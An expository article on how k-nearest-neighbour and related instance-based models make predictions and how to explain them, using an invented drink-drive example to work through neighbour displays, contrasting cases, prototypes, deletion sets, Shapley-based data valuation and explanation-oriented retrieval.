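# Explaining nearest-neighbour and other instance-based models to people

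## How instance-based models predict, and what there is to explain

Instance-based models are machine-learning models that keep their training examples and predict by comparing each new input with them. The most familiar is the k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN), which finds the k training examples most similar to the new input and outputs their most common label. The new input is the *query*, and each labelled training example the model keeps is a *stored case*.

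Most other methods use the training examples to fit a formula or a set of rules, and can then discard them. k-NN does almost all its computation when the query arrives, which explains some of the other names that *k-Nearest Neighbour Classifiers* (Cunningham and Delany, 2020) lists for it: lazy learning, memory-based classification and case-based classification.

*Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (Chen and Shah, 2018) traces the nearest-neighbour idea to the *Book of Optics*, where the scholar Alhazen used it in the early eleventh century to explain how people recognise what they see. Alhazen's version also allowed for no answer when an object was too unlike everything seen before. Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges formalised the k-NN rule in 1951, and Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved a limit on how often it errs in 1967.

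People still use these models a good deal. Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, say distance-based classifiers are often the best available choice for tabular data, and cite work on faults in industrial bearings, chemistry, finance and earthquakes. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, report less favourable results from a benchmark on 216 real datasets. On classification, k-NN's scores overlapped heavily with those of most other models. On regression, where the task is to predict a number, its scores varied widely between datasets, and it was weak on small datasets with many features.

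A newer use of k-NN is search. *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026) points out that k-NN has become central to vector databases, which store text or images as embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a trained neural network represents its inputs. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives relevant passages before it answers a question, finds those passages by a nearest-neighbour search over embeddings. This search returns the neighbours themselves instead of taking a vote among them.

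### The rule on six cases

An example with invented figures, which are not a guide to driving, shows the arithmetic. A model predicts whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit from their weight and the units of alcohol they have drunk. The query is a 70 kg person who has drunk 5 units. The true rule, which the model is not given, is that a person is over the limit when units divided by weight in kilograms exceeds 0.057.

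The model needs a *distance function*, a formula that turns the differences between two inputs into one number, small for similar inputs. Here it is

$$d = \sqrt{(\text{difference in units})^2 + \left(\frac{\text{difference in kg}}{10}\right)^2}$$

and the six stored cases lie at these distances from the query:

| Case | Units | Weight (kg) | Units ÷ kg | Label | Distance to query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
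| A | 5 | 62 | 0.081 | over | 0.80 |
| B | 6 | 70 | 0.086 | over | 1.00 |
| C | 4 | 75 | 0.053 | under | 1.12 |
| D | 5 | 84 | 0.060 | over | 1.40 |
| E | 3 | 80 | 0.038 | under | 2.24 |
| F | 8 | 68 | 0.118 | over | 3.01 |

Person A drank the same amount as the query and weighs 8 kg less, so the distance is √(0² + 0.8²) = 0.80. Person C drank one unit less and weighs 5 kg more, so the distance is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12. With k = 3, the neighbours are A, B and C. Two are labelled "over" and one is labelled "under", so 3-NN outputs "over", which is correct because 5 / 70 = 0.071.

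### Weighted votes and kernels

A plain vote counts all neighbours equally, so C counts for as much as A although it lies 40% further away. Distance-weighted k-NN fixes this by giving each neighbour a vote of $1/d^p$. Cunningham and Delany normally set p to 1, and a larger p further reduces the influence of more distant neighbours. With p = 1, the label "over" gets 1.25 + 1.00 = 2.25 and "under" gets 0.89. With p = 2, the totals are 2.56 and 0.80. One drawback is that a stored case identical to the query gets an infinite vote. Votes of $e^{-d}$, another option in the same tutorial, can never exceed 1, and here they total 0.82 for "over" and 0.33 for "under".

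Chen and Shah treat k-NN as one member of a family of weighted majority votes. A fixed-radius classifier gives an equal vote to every stored case within a set distance of the query. A radius of 1.2 picks out A, B and C again. A radius of 0.5 picks out none, so Chen and Shah's formula returns a default label that no stored case supports. A kernel classifier instead lets every stored case vote, weighted by a function of distance called the *kernel*, which shrinks as distance grows. With the kernel $e^{-d^2}$, the six cases receive weights of about 0.53, 0.37, 0.29, 0.14, 0.007 and 0.0001. "Over" wins by 1.04 to 0.29, and D now has a small vote.

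The kernel support vector machine (SVM) adds a further step, because training decides how much each stored case counts. In the notation of Bley and colleagues, with the common Gaussian kernel, the label is the sign of

$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell} y_\ell \, \alpha_\ell \, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - u_\ell \rVert^2} + \theta$$

Here $u_\ell$ is a stored case, $y_\ell$ is its label (+1 or −1) and $\alpha_\ell$ is the weight that training gave it. The number γ sets how fast similarity fades with distance, and θ is a constant. Training picks out a subset of the cases, the support vectors, and only those enter the sum. k-NN fits the same mould:

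$$f(x) = \sum_{\ell} y_\ell \, \mathbf{1}\{\lVert x - u_\ell \rVert \le d_k(x)\}$$

The bracketed term is 1 for a case no further away than the k-th neighbour and 0 for every other case. For the drink-drive query the sum is +1 +1 −1 = +1, which means "over".

A 3-NN model computes its prediction from exactly three cases, all weighted equally. An SVM may sum over hundreds of support vectors with unequal weights, so an explanation that lists only the three most similar ones describes only part of the sum.

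### Four choices behind every answer

*Clinical Relationships Extraction Techniques from Patient Narratives* (2013), which covers methods for medical text, names three key elements of k-NN: a set of labelled objects, a distance and the value of k. For the purposes of explanation it helps to count the labels separately, because a case can be genuine while its label is wrong. That makes four choices, all of them settled before the query arrives. (An SVM rests on the same cases, labels and distance, with γ and the learned weights in place of k.)

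The output depends on which cases are stored. Without A and B, the three nearest would be C, D and E, and the output would change to "under". Developers remove cases to save time or to clean up the data. Cunningham and Delany describe an editing rule by Dennis Wilson that deletes as noise every stored case whose label disagrees with its k nearest neighbours, and they warn that this kind of noise reduction can also delete genuine borderline cases. Applied to the six cases here with k = 3, the rule deletes C, D and E, although all three are correctly labelled. Only "over" cases remain, so the output for every later query is "over".

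The prediction also depends on the labels. If a clerk had entered A as "under", the vote would have gone two to one the other way, even with every distance unchanged.

Choosing a distance function involves several decisions. Dividing kilograms by 10 makes 10 kg count as much as one unit of alcohol. Squaring the differences is another decision. The basic distance that Cunningham and Delany give adds up the weighted differences without squaring them, which puts D (1.40) nearer to the query than C (1.50) and changes the vote to three to none. A reader who sees only the vote would now think the case clear-cut, although nothing about the drinker has changed. Chen and Shah write that in practice people often choose the distance ad hoc to suit the application, and that a poor choice can make prediction impossible. Every feature in the formula also affects the distance, relevant or not, so a column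 of house numbers would change the order of the neighbours as readily as body weight does.

The choice of k matters, even though every value from 1 to 6 gives "over" in the example. At k = 6 all the stored cases vote on every query, so "over" wins by four to two even for somebody who has drunk nothing. At k = 1 each stored case is its own nearest neighbour, so the model scores 100% on its own training data, and one wrong label decides the prediction for every query closest to that case. A small k makes predictions sensitive to noisy labels, while a large k brings in cases too unlike the query. Chen and Shah recommend an intermediate value, and the right one depends on the data.

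An odd k prevents a tied vote between two labels, but two cases at exactly the same distance can still tie for the last of the k places. Barceló and colleagues resolve such ties in favour of the positive label, while Chen and Shah break them at random. When this kind of tie decides the output, a full explanation has to include the tie-breaking rule.

### Two questions about one answer

A person who receives the output "over" may want to know why the model produced it. A complete answer can be given by listing the stored cases and their labels, the distance formula, the value of k (here 3), and the nearest cases (A, B and C), two of which are labelled "over". Such an answer is a *faithful explanation*, one that correctly describes how the model reached its output, whether or not the output is true.

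Or the person may want to know why anyone should believe that the 70 kg drinker is over the limit. A *checkable justification* answers this question by giving a reason to believe the output, one that a person can test without trusting the model. In this invented world, the reason is that five divided by 70 is 0.071, which exceeds 0.057. Anyone who accepts the rule can do the division without knowing that there is a model.

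It is easy to have a faithful explanation without a correct output, or the reverse. For example, a new query might be a person of 68 kg who has drunk 4 units. The three nearest cases are C (0.70), A (1.17) and E (1.56), so 3-NN outputs "under" by two votes to one. The explanation is as faithful as before, and all its numbers are right, but the output is wrong, because 4 divided by 68 is 0.059. Someone comparing the two lists of neighbours, each with a two-to-one vote, could not tell from them which output is correct.

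Conversely, the division justifies "over" for the 70 kg drinker, but the model never divides anything by a person's weight. Giving the division as the model's reason would therefore be an unfaithful explanation of a correct output. Researchers in case-based reasoning, the branch of AI that solves new problems by reusing solutions to old ones, have long treated describing how a system works and justifying its output as separate goals, which they call transparency and justification.

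The fact that two of the three most similar people were over the limit is still some reason to believe the output, provided that the stored labels are right and that people who are close under the formula are also alike in whatever determines the label. A person has to look beyond the three neighbours to check either condition.

### Whether k-NN is interpretable by nature

k-NN has a reputation as a model that explains itself, and the reputation rests mainly on faithful explanation. Billa and colleagues count it among the "intrinsically interpretable" models because its prediction depends wholly on the nearest stored cases, so that a person can trace the prediction back to them with no approximation on the way. Post-hoc methods, by contrast, build a simplified account of a complex model after its training, and that account may misdescribe the model.

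Billa and colleagues distinguish three kinds of interpretability. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take in the whole of it and work out its output, *decomposable* if a person can understand each part separately, and *algorithmically transparent* if the procedure from input to output is open to scrutiny. They classify k-NN as algorithmically transparent on the basis of its structure. Their benchmark compared accuracy and running time, and did not measure how well people understood any of the models.

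Chen and Shah point out that a developer whose model errs on test queries can look up the neighbours of each failed query and will often see what is wrong with the features or the distance. When the model does well, the neighbours show which training examples drive a given output. Chen and Shah consider this vital in healthcare, where software has to meet a high burden of proof before it influences a decision. Cunningham and Delany also list explanation among the advantages of k-NN, but only where an analysis of the neighbours is useful as an explanation.

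Barceló and colleagues call the usual view of k-NN as "self-interpretable" overly simplistic, since it holds only where a person can understand the individual cases and their features. The drink-drive example meets this condition, because "A drank the same and weighed 8 kg less" is easy to understand. If each stored case were instead a patient record with 2,000 laboratory values, the same method would give k lists of 2,000 numbers, along with a distance that combines all of them. A doctor could inspect every step and still learn almost nothing. Billa and colleagues argue that the similarity measure makes each feature's influence directly observable, but here that is true only in the sense that the doctor could print out all 2,000 terms of the distance.

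The number of features is an imperfect measure of readability, though. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, yet a person can see at a glance that the query and its neighbour are both fours. They can't see at a glance which pixels made this four nearer to the query than some nine. This gap between recognising a neighbour and understanding why it is near is wider in search over embeddings, because people can read the passage that the search returned but can't interpret the numbers that placed it near the query.

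## Explaining by stored cases: neighbours, contrasting cases and shares of credit

A k-NN model computes its output from stored cases, so the natural way to explain the output is to show some of them. Which ones to show depends on what the person wants to know. For the 70 kg drinker, the neighbours A, B and C show where the output "over" came from, while the closest person who was under the limit shows how close the drinker was to the other answer. Somebody new to the data may first want to see a typical "over" case. None of these displays measures how much each case mattered, so researchers have borrowed a formula from game theory to do that.

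### The neighbours that voted

A plain k-NN system can explain a prediction by showing the k cases it used, and someone who knows that one of those records is wrong can object to it.

*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (2019) describes a similar display for people who review fraud alerts. The software retrieves the k past cases most similar to the new one and plots them as points coloured by true class, with similar cases close together. However, the alerts come from a separate black-box model, not from a vote among the plotted cases. The cases help a reviewer judge whether an alert is right but don't explain how the model arrived at it.

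Even when the neighbours did vote, the list can mislead by what it leaves out. It doesn't show that case D, another "over", missed third place by a distance of 0.28. The two-to-one vote therefore looks more fragile than it is, because if A's record turned out to be worthless, D would move up and the output would stay "over". In *Explanation oriented retrieval*, Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argue that the nearest neighbour may not be the best case to show, because a case between the query and the class boundary is more convincing (see the next section).

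### The nearest unlike neighbour

The *nearest unlike neighbour* is the closest stored case whose label differs from the predicted one. The system finds it by checking cases in order of distance until it reaches one with a different label. For the drinker this is C, who drank one unit less and weighs 5 kg more. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) cites a 1995 paper by B. V. Dasarathy that proposed using the nearest unlike neighbour to help estimate confidence in a decision. An unlike case very close to the query is a warning that the output could easily have been different.

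It can also teach people something about the domain. Nugent, Doyle and Cunningham (2004), in *Gaining Insight through Case-Based Explanation*, reason that when two similar cases have different outcomes, the features that differ must account for this, unless noise in the data is the cause. If a clerk had mislabelled C, the comparison with it would teach the drinker something false.

The comparison is also hard to interpret when several features differ at once. C differs from the query in both units and weight, and a reader might assume that only one of them mattered. Under the true rule, the drinker gets under the limit of 0.057 only if both change. At 70 kg, 4 units give 0.0571, just above the limit, and at 75 kg, 5 units give 0.067.

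Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a nearest unlike neighbour "good" if it differs from the query in at most two features. They took this threshold from research on how people learn categories, not from tests of explanations. In their drink-drive example, a man of 80 kg who drank six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. A good unlike neighbour is a man with the same details who drank the six units over an hour and a half and is under the limit.

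Such cases are scarce. Keane and Smyth compared all pairs of cases with different labels in 20 standard datasets, and in nearly every dataset fewer than 1% of the pairs differed in two features or fewer. This figure understates how many people could receive a good explanation, because it treats 70.0 kg and 70.1 kg as different and because a query needs only one good partner among thousands of cases. Even when Keane and Smyth allowed a tolerance of 1–2% and counted cases instead of pairs, only about 11% of the cases in five datasets had a good unlike neighbour. This scarcity is the main reason many systems compute an artificial contrasting case instead of looking one up.

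When k is greater than 1, the neighbours of a stored case can outvote its own label, so a person who matched the nearest unlike neighbour exactly might still receive the original output.

People do not necessarily like contrasting cases either. In *Cases are King*, Gates, Leake and Wilkerson asked 89 people to rate explanations of drink-drive predictions. Participants found the explanation more convincing, and trusted the system more, when they saw only the nearest neighbour than when they also saw the nearest unlike neighbour. However, about half of the predictions were wrong, so the lower trust may have been justified.

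### Prototypes and criticisms

A *prototype* is a stored case that represents many similar ones. The system chooses it for the dataset as a whole, before any query arrives, so it shows what cases with its label usually look like.

Bien and Tibshirani's 2011 formulation, described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), is one of several ways to choose prototypes. It draws a ball of fixed radius around each prototype and counts two kinds of failure: training cases that no prototype of their own class covers, and cases that a prototype of another class covers. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) adds that the resulting prototypes become the stored cases of a nearest-neighbour classifier. These prototypes vote on the classifier's predictions, so showing them is part of a faithful explanation.

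MMD-critic, which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for prototypes whose distribution resembles that of the data. It minimises a quantity called the squared maximum mean discrepancy. For n cases x, m prototypes z and a kernel κ that measures similarity, this is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} \kappa(z_i, z_j) \;-\; \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} \kappa(z_i, x_j) \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} \kappa(x_i, x_j)$$

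The first term penalises prototypes that resemble each other, and the middle term rewards prototypes that resemble the data. The last term doesn't depend on which prototypes are chosen. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) describes the search as starting with no prototypes and repeatedly adding the case that lowers the total most.

The algorithm first picks whichever of the example's four "over" cases has the highest average similarity to all four. With the kernel $e^{-d^2}$, the averages are 0.316 for B, 0.300 for A, 0.265 for D and 0.254 for F, so B is the first prototype.

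A *criticism* is a case that the prototypes represent badly. MMD-critic selects cases whose average similarity to the data differs most from their average similarity to the prototypes, with an extra term that favours variety. With B as the only prototype, the difference is 0.24 for F, 0.21 for D and 0.11 for A, so the criticism is F, who drank eight units. A person who sees B and F together learns that "over" covers both the ordinary case and the extreme one. *SAMOSA* (2025) describes a pilot study by Kim and colleagues in which people classified examples most accurately after seeing both prototypes and criticisms.

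Later methods select prototypes differently. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a non-negative weight for its importance. *SPOT* (2021) selects prototypes by optimal transport, which measures how much work it takes to move one distribution onto another.

A prototype can mislead because it does not depend on the query. B remains the prototype whoever the drinker is, so it illustrates the label "over" without explaining any particular output. (Some neural networks, however, do compute their outputs from prototypes that they learn in training.) Criticisms are ambiguous because, as *MARGIN* (2017) points out, they often consist of boundary cases, outliers and points from thinly sampled regions. F is a genuine heavy drinker, but a record with a typing error could look just as odd, and a person would have to check the record to tell the difference.

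### Removing the neighbours and retraining

Developers also use nearest neighbours to explain neural networks, which do not make predictions by a vote among stored cases. In *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021) tested whether such neighbours influence the network's output. They used the MNIST images of digits and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

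They first had to choose which layer of the network to measure distance in, since each layer represents an image by different numbers. For 1,000 test images from each collection, they checked how often the nearest training image had the label that the network predicted. Agreement rose from layer to layer, from 0.962 to 0.998 on MNIST and from 0.328 to 0.881 on CIFAR-10, so they used the last layer. Even there, the nearest image did not have the predicted label for about 12% of the CIFAR-10 images.

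Then, for each of 500 test images, they deleted its k nearest neighbours from the training data, trained a new network from scratch and compared the outputs. They did this for k = 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20.

| Neighbours deleted | Outputs that changed, MNIST | Outputs that changed, CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% |

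The effect does not tend to grow as the number of deleted neighbours rises from one to twenty, though it should if the neighbours were the reason for the output. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the network can learn enough from the remaining images. That explanation fits MNIST well, but on CIFAR-10 much of the change seems more likely to come from retraining itself, because two networks trained from scratch on the same images will disagree on some test images anyway. The network's error measure (its loss) also fell for about two thirds of the CIFAR-10 test images, which is odd if the deleted images had been supporting the right answer. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no runs in which they deleted random images or none at all, so we can't tell from their figures how much the neighbours contributed.

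They also compared the neighbours with the training images that influence functions rank highest. An influence function estimates how a test loss would change if one training example were removed. The results were similar, with changes of 19–23% on CIFAR-10. But to save computing time, they searched for influential images in a sample of only 1,000 and retrained only the last layer, so the similarity is weak evidence.

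### Deletion sets

Deletion is far easier to interpret in a real k-NN model because there is no training to repeat and the next nearest case replaces a deleted neighbour. In the drink-drive example, no single deletion changes the output, but deleting any two of A, B and D changes it to "under" by two votes to one. Without A and B, the neighbours are C, D and E; without A and D, they are B, C and E; and without B and D, they are A, C and E.

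A *deletion set* is a set of stored cases whose removal changes the output. The smallest ones here have two members, so the output "over" would not change if any one bad record were removed. But the records may not be independent evidence. If A, B and D were all tested on the same faulty breathalyser, all three records would be unreliable.

For models that do need training, trying every subset is impractical. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) gives an approximate method that estimates how removing each training point would shift the model's parameters and hence the prediction, sorts the points by this estimate, and collects them until the estimated prediction crosses the threshold. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (2023) changes labels instead, which takes fewer points, as it does in the six cases. Relabelling either A or B alone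 turns the output to "under", because a relabelled neighbour keeps its place and votes the other way. Relabelling D has no effect, since D doesn't vote.

### Dividing the credit

The *leave-one-out value*, which scores each case by how much the vote share for "over" falls when that case alone is missing, works badly here. The share is 2/3 with all six cases. Removing either A or B leaves it at 2/3, because D replaces the missing case and also votes "over", so A and B both score zero. Removing C raises it to 1, so C scores −1/3. C, the neighbour that voted against the output, is therefore the only case with a non-zero score. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, show that the problem gets worse with redundant data. In their example, three cases had non-zero leave-one-out values, but none did after they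 duplicated the dataset.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture, also takes account of what a case would add to smaller collections. Let v(S) be the worth of a set S of stored cases. The share of case i among N cases is

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

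where D is the full set of cases. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, define v(S) for k-NN as the number of cases with the right label among the k nearest members of S, divided by k. To explain an output, one counts the predicted label instead, which in this example is the same.

The Shapley value of a case is the average amount it adds to the vote share for "over" when the six cases enter an empty model one at a time, taken over all 720 possible orders. Suppose the order is F, C, A, D, B, E. F raises the share from 0 to 1/3, C adds nothing, and A raises it to 2/3. The three places are now full. D replaces F, B replaces D, and E is too far away to enter, and the share stays at 2/3 throughout. In this order, F and A are each credited with 1/3 and the other cases with nothing.

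Jia and colleagues chose it because no other rule has all of the following properties:

- The shares add up to the worth of the full set.
- Two cases that add the same to every set get the same share.
- A case that never adds anything gets zero.
- Shares for several queries can be added together.

In general the calculation takes in every subset, of which there are 64 for six cases and more than 10³⁰ for a hundred. For k-NN there is a shortcut. Number the cases from nearest to farthest, and write 1[·] for a term that is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With y as the label to explain and N at least as large as k, Jia and colleagues prove that

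$$s_N = \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_N = y]}{N}, \qquad s_i = s_{i+1} + \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_i = y] - \mathbf{1}[y_{i+1} = y]}{k} \cdot \frac{\min(k, i)}{i}$$

The proof compares two adjacent cases in the ranking, i and i + 1. Suppose either one is added to any set of the other cases. If k or more members of the set are nearer to the query, neither case would be among the k nearest, so the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, either case would be among the k nearest and would displace the same case, if any, so the results differ only if the labels do, and then by 1/k. The factor min(k, i)/i is the chance that fewer than k nearer cases have arrived first.

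The calculation starts from the farthest case and works inwards. For the drinker, with k = 3:

| Case | Label | Calculation | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F | over | 1/6 | 0.167 |
| E | under | 0.167 − (1/3 × 3/5) | −0.033 |
| D | over | −0.033 + (1/3 × 3/4) | 0.217 |
| C | under | 0.217 − 1/3 | −0.117 |
| B | over | −0.117 + 1/3 | 0.217 |
| A | over | 0.217 + 0 | 0.217 |

The shares sum to 0.667, the share of the vote that "over" received.

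Sorting the N stored cases by distance takes most of the time, because the computer then needs only one short step for each case. The total time grows as N log N. *Data Valuation with Nearest Neighbor Explainers*, a tutorial for the shapiq software library, reports an average of 0.18 seconds per query for 100,000 stored cases. An approximation takes even less time. Jia and colleagues show that the 100 nearest cases are enough to keep the error to at most 0.01, as long as k is no larger than 100.

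### Why D gets as much as A

D did not vote, yet it gets the same share as A and B, because D and A are interchangeable in every smaller collection. In any set that contains neither of them, only B and C can be nearer to the query than D, so D would take one of the three places if added. So would A. Each would add an "over" vote and displace the same case if the places were full, so their shares must be equal. In the recursion, the factor min(k, i)/i equals 1 for every i up to k, so the k + 1 nearest cases differ in their shares only if their labels differ.

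This agrees with the deletion sets, where the same three cases matter and deleting any two of them changes the output. A share of 0.217 does not mean that the case voted, so a display that lists the shares should also mark which cases did.

F's share is harder to defend. F gets 0.167, more than three quarters of A's share, although it can enter the vote only if fewer than three of the other five cases are present. The Shapley value gives collections of one or two cases as much total weight as collections of three or four, and F's whole share comes from the small collections. F's distance does not affect its share, because the farthest "over" case always gets 1/N, whether the person drank 8 units or 80.

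The Banzhaf value, which Zhang and colleagues compute, weights every subset equally instead. Most subsets of a large dataset are medium-sized, so distant cases get almost nothing. With 26 stored cases and k = 3, the farthest "over" case would have a Shapley value of 0.038 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.000003. When Zhang and colleagues added randomly labelled cases far from the query, the original cases lost over 25% of their total Shapley value but none of their Banzhaf value. However, Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the vote share.

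The shares also depend on how v(S) is defined. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"*, point out that the original definition divides by k even when S has fewer than k members. A model with one "over" case would give "over" the whole vote, but under that definition its value is only 1/3. They instead divide by the number of cases present and treat an empty model as a random guess, worth 1/2 when there are two labels. On the six cases, A, B and D still tie, at 0.189. E falls from −0.033 to −0.228, because adding an "under" case can now lower the "over" share of the vote even when S has fewer than k members. Both sets of shares are exact, so a reader needs to know which definition produced them.

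### Shares in a weighted vote

Weighted k-NN gives nearer neighbours larger votes, which breaks the tie. The last column below uses votes of 1/d and otherwise follows Wang and Jia's definition.

| Case | Leave-one-out | Shapley, original | Shapley, corrected | Shapley, corrected, votes of 1/d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (over) | 0 | 0.217 | 0.189 | 0.229 |
| B (over) | 0 | 0.217 | 0.189 | 0.205 |
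| C (under) | −0.333 | −0.117 | −0.311 | −0.331 |
| D (over) | 0 | 0.217 | 0.189 | 0.176 |
| E (under) | 0 | −0.033 | −0.228 | −0.181 |
| F (over) | 0 | 0.167 | 0.139 | 0.117 |

D now comes third among the "over" cases, as its distance would suggest, but it still gets most of what A gets.

The weighted shares can be worked out by hand for six cases, but for large datasets they were long impractical to compute. The difficulty is that the vote share divides by the total weight of the neighbours, which changes from subset to subset. The only exact method that Jia and colleagues found goes through the possible sets of neighbours, and for N cases and k neighbours its running time grows as N to the power k. In *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms*, Wang, Mittal and Jia (2024) avoided the division by scoring only whether the model's prediction is right. They also rounded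 the weights to eight levels, and with both changes the running time grows with the square of N. They found that weighted shares were also better than unweighted ones at identifying mislabelled data on most of 13 datasets.

Lyu and Peng (2026), in *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression*, handle the division efficiently by grouping subsets whose neighbours have the same total weight. If two subsets each have a total weight of 3, and "over" holds 1 of it in the first and 2 in the second, its vote shares add up to (1 + 2)/3. The computer can therefore add the numerators and divide once for the whole group. After sorting, the computing time grows only in proportion to N. In their regression tests with k = 5, a query took 8.5 seconds with 100,000 stored cases.

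Before this, users had to estimate the shares from a random sample of orders. Lyu and Peng ran this sampling for the same computing time as their exact method and compared the two rankings by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. With ten test queries, τ fell from 0.93 at 150 stored cases to 0.34 at 100,000. Sampling did as well as the exact values for finding corrupted records. But a person who asks which cases counted most for an output could get a different list on each run. In a separate test with 3,000 sampled orders, two runs disagreed on 11% to 62% of the top tenth of cases, with more disagreement on larger datasets.

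### Neighbours that do not repeat each other

All these schemes keep the k nearest cases, even if several of them are nearly the same. Non-negative kernel regression (NNK), which Shekkizhar and Ortega (2020), in *DeepNNK*, turned into a way of explaining neural networks, starts from the k nearest cases and then drops the redundant ones. It looks for weights θ, none of them negative, that minimise

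$$1 - 2\,\theta^{\top} K_{S,*} + \theta^{\top} K_{S,S}\,\theta$$

Here $K_{S,*}$ holds the similarity of each candidate to the query, and $K_{S,S}$ holds the similarities between the candidates. The middle term favours cases that resemble the query, and the last term penalises cases that resemble each other. Cases with zero weight drop out, and the rest vote in proportion to their weights.

With the kernel $e^{-d^2}$ and all six drinkers as candidates, NNK keeps A, B, C and D, with weights of 0.436, 0.258, 0.226 and 0.080 after scaling to a sum of 1. "Over" wins by 0.774 to 0.226. E drops out because it lies in exactly the same direction from the query as C, but twice as far away. C drank one unit less than the query and weighs 5 kg more, while E drank two units less and weighs 10 kg more. F, also dropped, lies in nearly the same direction as B. The reader therefore sees four cases that each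 differ from the query in a different way. The number of cases also depends less on the choice of k. Starting from four or five candidates gives the same four neighbours, and *Channel redundancy and overlap in convolutional neural networks with channel-wise NNK graphs* (2021) also describes the number as nearly constant when k grows.

In *GraphNNK*, Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026) tried NNK on NCI1, a standard collection of chemical compounds stored as graphs. They trained a neural network to turn each graph into an embedding, then replaced its last layer with an NNK vote among the 50 nearest training graphs. The graphs NNK lists therefore determine the output, unlike the neighbours in Yadav and Chaudhuri's experiment. With the version of the network that did best on validation data, accuracy at one point in training was 0.827 for NNK and 0.779 for the ordinary last layer. With the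 network from the end of training, NNK generally did worse than the ordinary layer.

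## Choosing a case that makes the answer more certain

The drink-drive example shows why the nearest neighbour may make a poor explanation. A drank the same 5 units as the 70 kg drinker but weighs 8 kg less, so A may have been over the limit only because of the lower weight. B also weighs 70 kg but drank 6 units, and the extra unit may have put B over. D is more convincing because D drank the same 5 units, weighs 84 kg and was still over. If alcohol affects lighter people more and nothing else differs, the 70 kg drinker must be over too. But D is the fourth nearest case, so 3-NN doesn't display it.

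D is an *a fortiori case*, a stored case that received the predicted label although its features spoke less strongly for that label than the query's do. D also supports an "even if" statement, which researchers call a semi-factual: even if the drinker had weighed 84 kg, the answer would have been "over". (3-NN agrees. For 5 units and 84 kg its neighbours are D, C and B, and two of them are "over".)

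### The condition

The argument needs a known direction for every feature, meaning that a higher value speaks either for the label or against it. For "over", units speak for it and weight against it. Nugent and colleagues point out that experts can often state such directions even where nobody understands the causes in detail. A stored case c with label s then supports the same label for a query q if

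$$c_j \preceq_s q_j \quad \text{for every feature } j$$

where $\preceq_s$ means "speaks for s no more strongly than". To support "over", the stored person must have drunk no more than the query and weigh no less. A fails on weight and B fails on units.

This test can cast doubt on a wrong output when the vote does not. 3-NN wrongly labelled the 68 kg person who drank 4 units "under". To support that label, a stored "under" case would need at least 4 units and a weight of at most 68 kg. C and E both weigh more, so no stored case supports it. No stored case supports "over" for this person either, so the lack of an a fortiori case is a reason for doubt but does not prove an error.

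### Searching towards the boundary

Doyle and colleagues proposed explanation-oriented retrieval, which predicts the label with k-NN and then ranks the stored cases by a separate score, their *explanation utility*. Cases with a different label score zero. For the rest, the utility is

$$\text{Exp}(x, q, s) = \frac{\sum_j w_j \,\text{exp}_j(x_j, q_j, s)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of feature j, and $\text{exp}_j$ is a curve that a domain expert defines for that feature and label. For units and the label "over", the curve is low for people who drank more than the query and high for people who drank less. Among those who drank less, it slopes gently down as the gap widens, because experts find remote cases less convincing. *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (Bridge and Cummins, 2005) reports that an expert preferred the case with the highest utility to the nearest neighbour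 in eight of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the query.

Because the utility is an average, the case with the highest utility can still fail the condition on one feature. The curves also take work, because five features and two labels require ten of them.

Bridge and Cummins therefore designed three rules that use only the classifier's own similarity measure. The simplest, Sim-Miss, finds the nearest unlike neighbour and shows the case with the predicted label that is closest to that neighbour. The drinker's nearest unlike neighbour is C. With the distance formula used so far, D is 1.35 from C, A is 1.64, B is 2.06 and F is 4.06, so the rule selects D.

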